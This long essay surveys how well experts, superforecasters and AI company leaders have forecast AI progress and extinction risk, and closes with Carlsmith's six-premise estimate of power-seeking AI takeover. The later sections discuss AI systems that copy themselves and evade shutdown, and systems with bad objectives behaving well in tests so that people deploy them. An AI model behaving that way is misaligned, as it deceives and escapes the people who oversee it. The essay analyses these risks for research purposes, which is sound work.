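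One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Another was when all occupations would become fully automatable. These are the years in which the respondents' combined forecast reached 50%:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% |
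| Machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be better at every task by 2047. For occupations, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which implies roughly 15% by 2047.

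A likely explanation for the 69-year gap is that most respondents had no settled date in mind. Someone thinking about "tasks" may picture a computer getting steadily better, while someone thinking about "occupations" may picture a surgeon or a priest. The survey therefore supports 2116 as the date AI researchers expect just as well as it supports 2047. The gap does not come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts assigns its question variants at random. A commenter on *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post about the gap, suggested that costs, laws and a preference for human workers could delay automation, but this might explain only a few years of it.

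Even the combined dates involve some judgement, because an analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends reporting a range instead of a single median, and gives a 20% probability by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

### The extinction question

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of this question. One set no time limit, one was about the next 100 years, and one was about humans being unable to control AI. Everyone also gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.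 Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace gives good reasons to doubt that this affected the results much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

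The 5% figure is still a poor guide to the size of the risk. In a separate study, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that her respondents meant anything so small, because people with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also acknowledges it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The surveys are strong evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, which many people used to deny, but Grace would treat the numbers as rough estimates.

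### A famous problem in mathematics

In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers answered the fourth survey, which AI Impacts released in 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other significant open problems.

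An error of 28 years looks disastrous, but a median does not rule out early dates. If a person gives an event a 50% chance within 30 years and the same chance each year, they give it 1 − 0.5^(3/30), or 7%, within three years. That happens to match the forecast of Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2027 | Log score |
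|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (inferred from the median) | about 7% | 2.7 |
| Todd | 7% | 2.7 |
| Median expert on the LEAP panel, 2025 | 10% | 2.3 |

All three did badly. The LEAP experts also had an easier question, because AI only had to "substantially assist" in solving the problem. The researchers' 7% may be too generous, since someone who expects AI to improve steadily would put less of the probability in the first few years. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

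Some forecasts in the earlier surveys were out of date when researchers made them. *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's 2025 article, points out that in 2023 researchers expected AI to manage simple Python programming in 2025, although it could probably already do so. Evidently, people can publish machine learning research without knowing what the newest systems can do, let alone being able to forecast the next ones.

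### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to ask AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Asking the same people repeatedly lets researchers see whether they change their minds and who forecasts well.

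In June 2026 the institute published the panel's first dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

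The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports could easily drop by writing "experts expect AGI in 2050". The chance that AGI arrives this century is 80%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050 if so is 50%, which makes the overall chance by 2050 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The question is also about when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

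Experts and superforecasters gave somewhat higher forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 than they had in 2025. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

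Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight and a half months is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is METR's older trend. The faster trend, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 6 hours by the end of the year.

LEAP's wording has also drawn criticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. A reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers by presenting them as probabilities. Such differences in wording may matter, given the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts answers.

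### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, a publication called AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the year's progress. The 421 people who did so were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

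| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of the forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |

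The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. It scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024. Much of the apparent accuracy on that benchmark therefore came from information released while the survey was open.

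The forecast for Cybench was too low partly because respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected scores to approach the practical maximum of about 90% because companies were competing for the top score. Epoch AI considers that reasoning sound and is not sure why scores fell short.

Forecasts on questions other than benchmarks were less accurate. Respondents put the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

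The most striking miss was revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used old data for OpenAI, when a better figure would have been about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. The old data therefore explain around 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

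### Todd's scoring and the revenue correction

In October 2026 Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with the past 18 months. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could use the panel's questions. These are the main results:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | LEAP experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
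| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The outcomes fell within his stated ranges for three of his own five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

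Experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were probably too low, but the test had too few problems to show by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the experts' median forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3. With so few problems, a model that solves 5 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even 15% is above the 14% that experts expected for the end of 2026.

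The revenue result also needs checking, because the reported figure for OpenAI's revenue was later lowered. In September 2026, many outlets gave its annualised revenue as $70 billion, but Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high because someone had adjusted it to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune reported in December that the revenue was still about $50 billion.

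Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September at around $65 billion. Adding $50 billion for OpenAI gives $115 billion, still well above the superforecasters' $90 billion. The two companies count partner sales differently, so a fairer comparison would reduce Anthropic's figure too. If it fell by the same proportion as OpenAI's, which went from $70 billion to $50 billion, it would be about $46 billion and the total would be $96 billion. With this correction, revenue may have passed $90 billion a month or two later than Todd thought, but the superforecasters' forecast was still too low.

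The correction does make Todd's own forecast look worse. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, about twice the corrected September total for the two largest. OpenAI's revenue has hardly grown since September. Todd had acknowledged that this might be his one overoptimistic forecast.

### What company leaders predicted

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were mostly the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who assumed that the things they expected in six months would take between six and 18 would have done well. Many of their statements are too vague to score. In January 2025, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and gave no date. Others are more definite:

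- In 2023 Dario Amodei said that an AI resembling a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. This has held up well.
- In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. On any ordinary reading this was wrong.
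- In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, one of many forecasts collected by jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*. By early 2026 AI was writing about that much at some AI companies. He was therefore some months early about the leading companies, and further off if he meant all software.
- Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

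Anthropic's forecast is the most important of these because it was an official company position with a definition and a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why an outside researcher was sceptical. AI now meets the definition in mathematics. Nobody has shown that it does in most other disciplines, but a few months remain before the forecast date.

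Company leaders' predictions were closer than most people's in these two years partly because progress was fast. The leaders have a financial reason to predict rapid progress and would probably have made similar predictions in a period of slow progress, so this does not show that they are the best forecasters.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra's forecasts are useful because she published them with probabilities and then graded them herself. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast a little above that in case the recent faster trend continued.

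Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a time horizon of 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). This was still below Cotra's median forecast, but only one more doubling was needed in ten months to reach it. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December. The forecast may be impossible to settle, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

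She had also made ten predictions about tasks. In each of five fields she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. In August she graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | done (*Pokémon*) | not done |
| Logistics | unclear (a child's birthday party) | not done (a wedding) |
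| Video | close | not done |
| Game design | probably done | not done |
| Mathematics | done (the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem) | arguably done (a publishable paper) |

Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks gives less support for this. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete, on average, five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 80% + 5 × 20%). About 60% of the period had passed, so an even pace would give three, and AI had completed three or four. Mathematics was clearly ahead of her predictions, but the other fields together were close to them.

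Some of the grades are also debatable. Two AI models helped her grade and gave different answers about the birthday party, which one rated as having probably happened without anyone documenting it. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that the systems could write the paper explaining the results. She gave herself the point "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

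### How far "too slow" holds

Forecasters underestimated AI on most of the questions above, with several exceptions. SWE-bench Verified scores, public concern and probably Todd's revenue figure fell short of the forecasts, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

Many of the underestimates also have the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and nobody knew whether this would last. Todd writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's horizon forecast was similar, and the LEAP panel's followed the old trend almost exactly.

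There were serious arguments for expecting a slowdown. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, explains that more than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which companies could not afford to increase at the same rate again. During 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Progress then continued on the faster trend. The misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons therefore come mostly from one mistake, which was to expect a slowdown. The misses on revenue and the Millennium problem have partly separate causes. Revenue depends on what customers will pay, and Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas.

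Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which may exaggerate how useful AI has become. Naam found that extrapolations of METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI reports from its internal work, and 41 times Google's. A three-hour forecast that was too low for METR's tasks could therefore have been too high for ordinary work. Revenue is the best counterevidence, because it depends on what customers will pay for rather than on benchmark scores.

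Grading forecasts before their deadline also favours the conclusion that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and Cotra scored hers in March and August. A grader can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be sure that one was too high until the deadline. Suppose ten forecasts have the same deadline, and five will turn out too low and five too high. Three months early, AI might already have passed three of the low ones while the five high ones were still open, so a grader would count three errors, all underestimates.

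This problem is worse for long-range forecasts. By 2026, people could show that a forecast of 2054 for a mathematical breakthrough was too late, but no one can show that a forecast of 2050 for AGI is too early until that date passes. Company leaders look overoptimistic partly because they named dates that have already passed.

The AI Digest survey largely avoids this bias, because its organisers chose the questions in advance and graded them after the year ended. Its results are the most mixed. On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was close on two, too low on two and too high on one. But its respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, so these results do not contradict Todd's finding that superforecasters and the public underestimated it.

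Overconfidence is a separate problem from underestimating the pace of progress. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would not fix this overconfidence.

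It is also unclear how much these misses should change anyone's date for AGI. If horizons double every 131 days instead of every seven months, and everything else between now and AGI speeds up in proportion, the LEAP experts' conditional median moves from 2050 to about 2041. But many people who expect AGI late also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, and doubt that this will lead to AGI soon. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it earlier, though the difference could be due to chance.

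## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Someone who forecasts benchmarks or revenue well may still be a poor judge of whether AI will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to study this problem. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of these subjects or on existential risk in general. The 172 questions ranged from AI benchmark scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100.

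Participants worked in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate teams.
3. The organisers combined them into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and could then revise its own.

The organisers paid for accuracy on the shorter-range questions and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. They also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better, so anyone with a convincing case for high or low risk had a financial reason to share it.

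### The risk estimates

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
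| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100 and 200 times by 2030. Even so, when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

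The two groups also expected AI to advance at different speeds, but this explains only a small part of the gap. They disagreed mostly about what would happen once AGI existed. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times.

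Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate hardly changed either group's estimates. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* partly blamed the format. One recalled that he worked with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

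The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many probably had settled views on AI risk before they joined. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. This suggests that part of the difference came from a general tendency to expect danger rather than from knowledge of AI.

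People who did best at reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though the top fifth included only five AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew, but the two groups predicted experts equally well.

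### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four were about AI's scores on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to the results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
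|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four questions were independent and each group were a single forecaster, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions, which lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1.

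The experts' advantage did not extend to green technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have been more accurate on AI simply because they expected every technology to improve quickly.

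Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants did only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat "no change" or trend extrapolation, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancelled out. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat "no change", but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median can't correct an error that most people share, such as underestimating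 how fast AI will improve.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk than the least accurate quarter.

One interpretation is that we can't use the accuracy of short-range forecasts to tell who judges long-run risk better. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a graph without knowing whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves.

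The other reading is that accuracy is related to beliefs about risk, but 38 mixed questions were too few to show it. Scores on so few questions depend heavily on luck, which weakens any correlation. If skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, the expected correlation in the data is 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss the relationship more than 40% of the time. The mixture of subjects makes the relationship even harder to detect, because someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would get an average score.

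On the same assumptions, a study with 200 independent questions would raise the share of variation due to skill to about 70%. It would need about 130 people to detect the relationship 80% of the time, compared with about 290 people for a study with 38 questions. For the larger study to be informative about AI risk, most of its questions should be about AI but depend on different things, such as robotics, regulation and failures of control. If the correlation were still near zero, that would be good evidence for the first reading.

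The questions also need to be ones that worried and unworried people answer differently. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to 45 short-term questions.

A more promising question, which resolves in 2030, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

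For now, the accuracy study gives no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, though the experts' better results on AI benchmarks are a modest point in their favour. One commenter noted that some of the strongest forecasters outside the tournament, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but he warned that the sample was small and had obvious biases.

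### The collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because participants had not engaged enough with the arguments. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of them had never encountered the case for AI extinction before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023.

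The team recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person summarised the other's view.

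The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed under a million or yearly output stayed under $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

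Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had themselves argued that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Both arguments rely on the fact that a long chain of steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Since this reasoning can be used to argue that either extinction or survival is unlikely, it does not settle which outcome should be the default.

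The groups agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

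### Questions that might change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question was by how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. For an estimate that moves from *q* to *p*, the size of the change is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

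They averaged D over the two possible answers, weighting each answer by how likely the person thought it was. They then divided this average by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

In their example, a person gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. Her expected information gain is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or 0.0104. Learning the final outcome would give her 0.500, so the answer to the shutdown question is expected to give her about 2% of the information she lacks. This was typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

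These are some of the results. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average to a group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
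| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would not react at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Presumably each group thinks that people whose reasoning it trusts would change their minds only if they had good evidence.

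The question about replication and shutdown reduced the expected disagreement the most, but only slightly. For one typical pair, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. They thought "no" was more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point.

The sceptics' low initial estimates partly explain this. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So on the sceptics' own estimates, the two sides are likely to move closer only if the feared events don't happen and the concerned group becomes less worried.

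The last question in the table has since resolved "yes", with the Navier–Stokes solution and, in November 2026, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, so their log score is better, at 1.6 against 2.3. But the sceptics had said that a "yes" would barely change their estimate of catastrophe, and the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried. This impressive advance in AI is therefore almost no evidence about the disagreement over risk. The other questions in the table run until 2030.

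It is also unclear whether people would change their minds as they predicted. The concerned group considered what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate of catastrophe in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one. Because of the mathematics result, the institute could test this directly by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again and comparing the answers with their 2023 predictions. Other events since then will also have affected their views, so the forecasters would need to say how much of any change came from the mathematics.

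### AI systems as forecasters

Participants in the collaboration also forecast whether an AI system would beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. It now looks much more likely because, according to Alexander, AI systems had already matched or beaten the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions by 2026.

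AI forecasters could solve the problem of small samples. A system can answer thousands of questions, enough to separate skill from luck, and researchers can check whether its answers stay the same when they reword a question. But a long record on ordinary questions does not establish skill on conditional ones. AI systems did worse on conditional questions in the institute's 2025 test, though they may have improved since. A conditional question can also be scored only if its condition is met, so 1,000 questions whose conditions each have a 5% chance would produce about 50 scores.

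There is less evidence about unprecedented events, and one recent example is discouraging. The best AI forecasters gave the same 5% forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems as the best humans. AI systems learn largely from what people have written, so they may share people's blind spots. If an AI forecaster agreed with the superforecasters that extinction is very unlikely, or with the experts who think it is more likely than that, this would be weak confirmation, because the AI was trained on both groups' arguments.

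Researchers could test this more thoroughly with a model trained only on text from before a certain year. They could ask it for the probabilities of many then unprecedented events, only some of which later happened. If its probabilities matched how often such events happened, its forecasts of AI takeover would deserve more trust than a record on ordinary questions could justify. However, even this test would include no event as extreme as a takeover.

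## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of takeover risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the question of AI takeover risk into six premises and gave a probability for each. This lets readers see which part of the reasoning they disagree with, which a single number would not.

Carlsmith asked how likely it is that, by 2070, humans permanently lose power to AI systems they can't control, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He did not assume that one system improves itself explosively or that a single AI comes to rule the world. Many systems of similar ability could together leave humans without power, just as humans collectively have power over chimpanzees without any one human ruling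 them.

### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over humans.

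Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
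| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his timelines estimate on research at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had recently posted her biological anchors model. He put the chance of incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness at 80%, because these abilities seem useful for many tasks and might emerge in capable systems even if nobody wanted them. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

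Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment harder to judge. Developers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour they can measure, not by choosing its objectives directly. A system with bad objectives might also behave well in tests so that people deploy it. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. Carlsmith thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking might do much to make systems safe in those situations.

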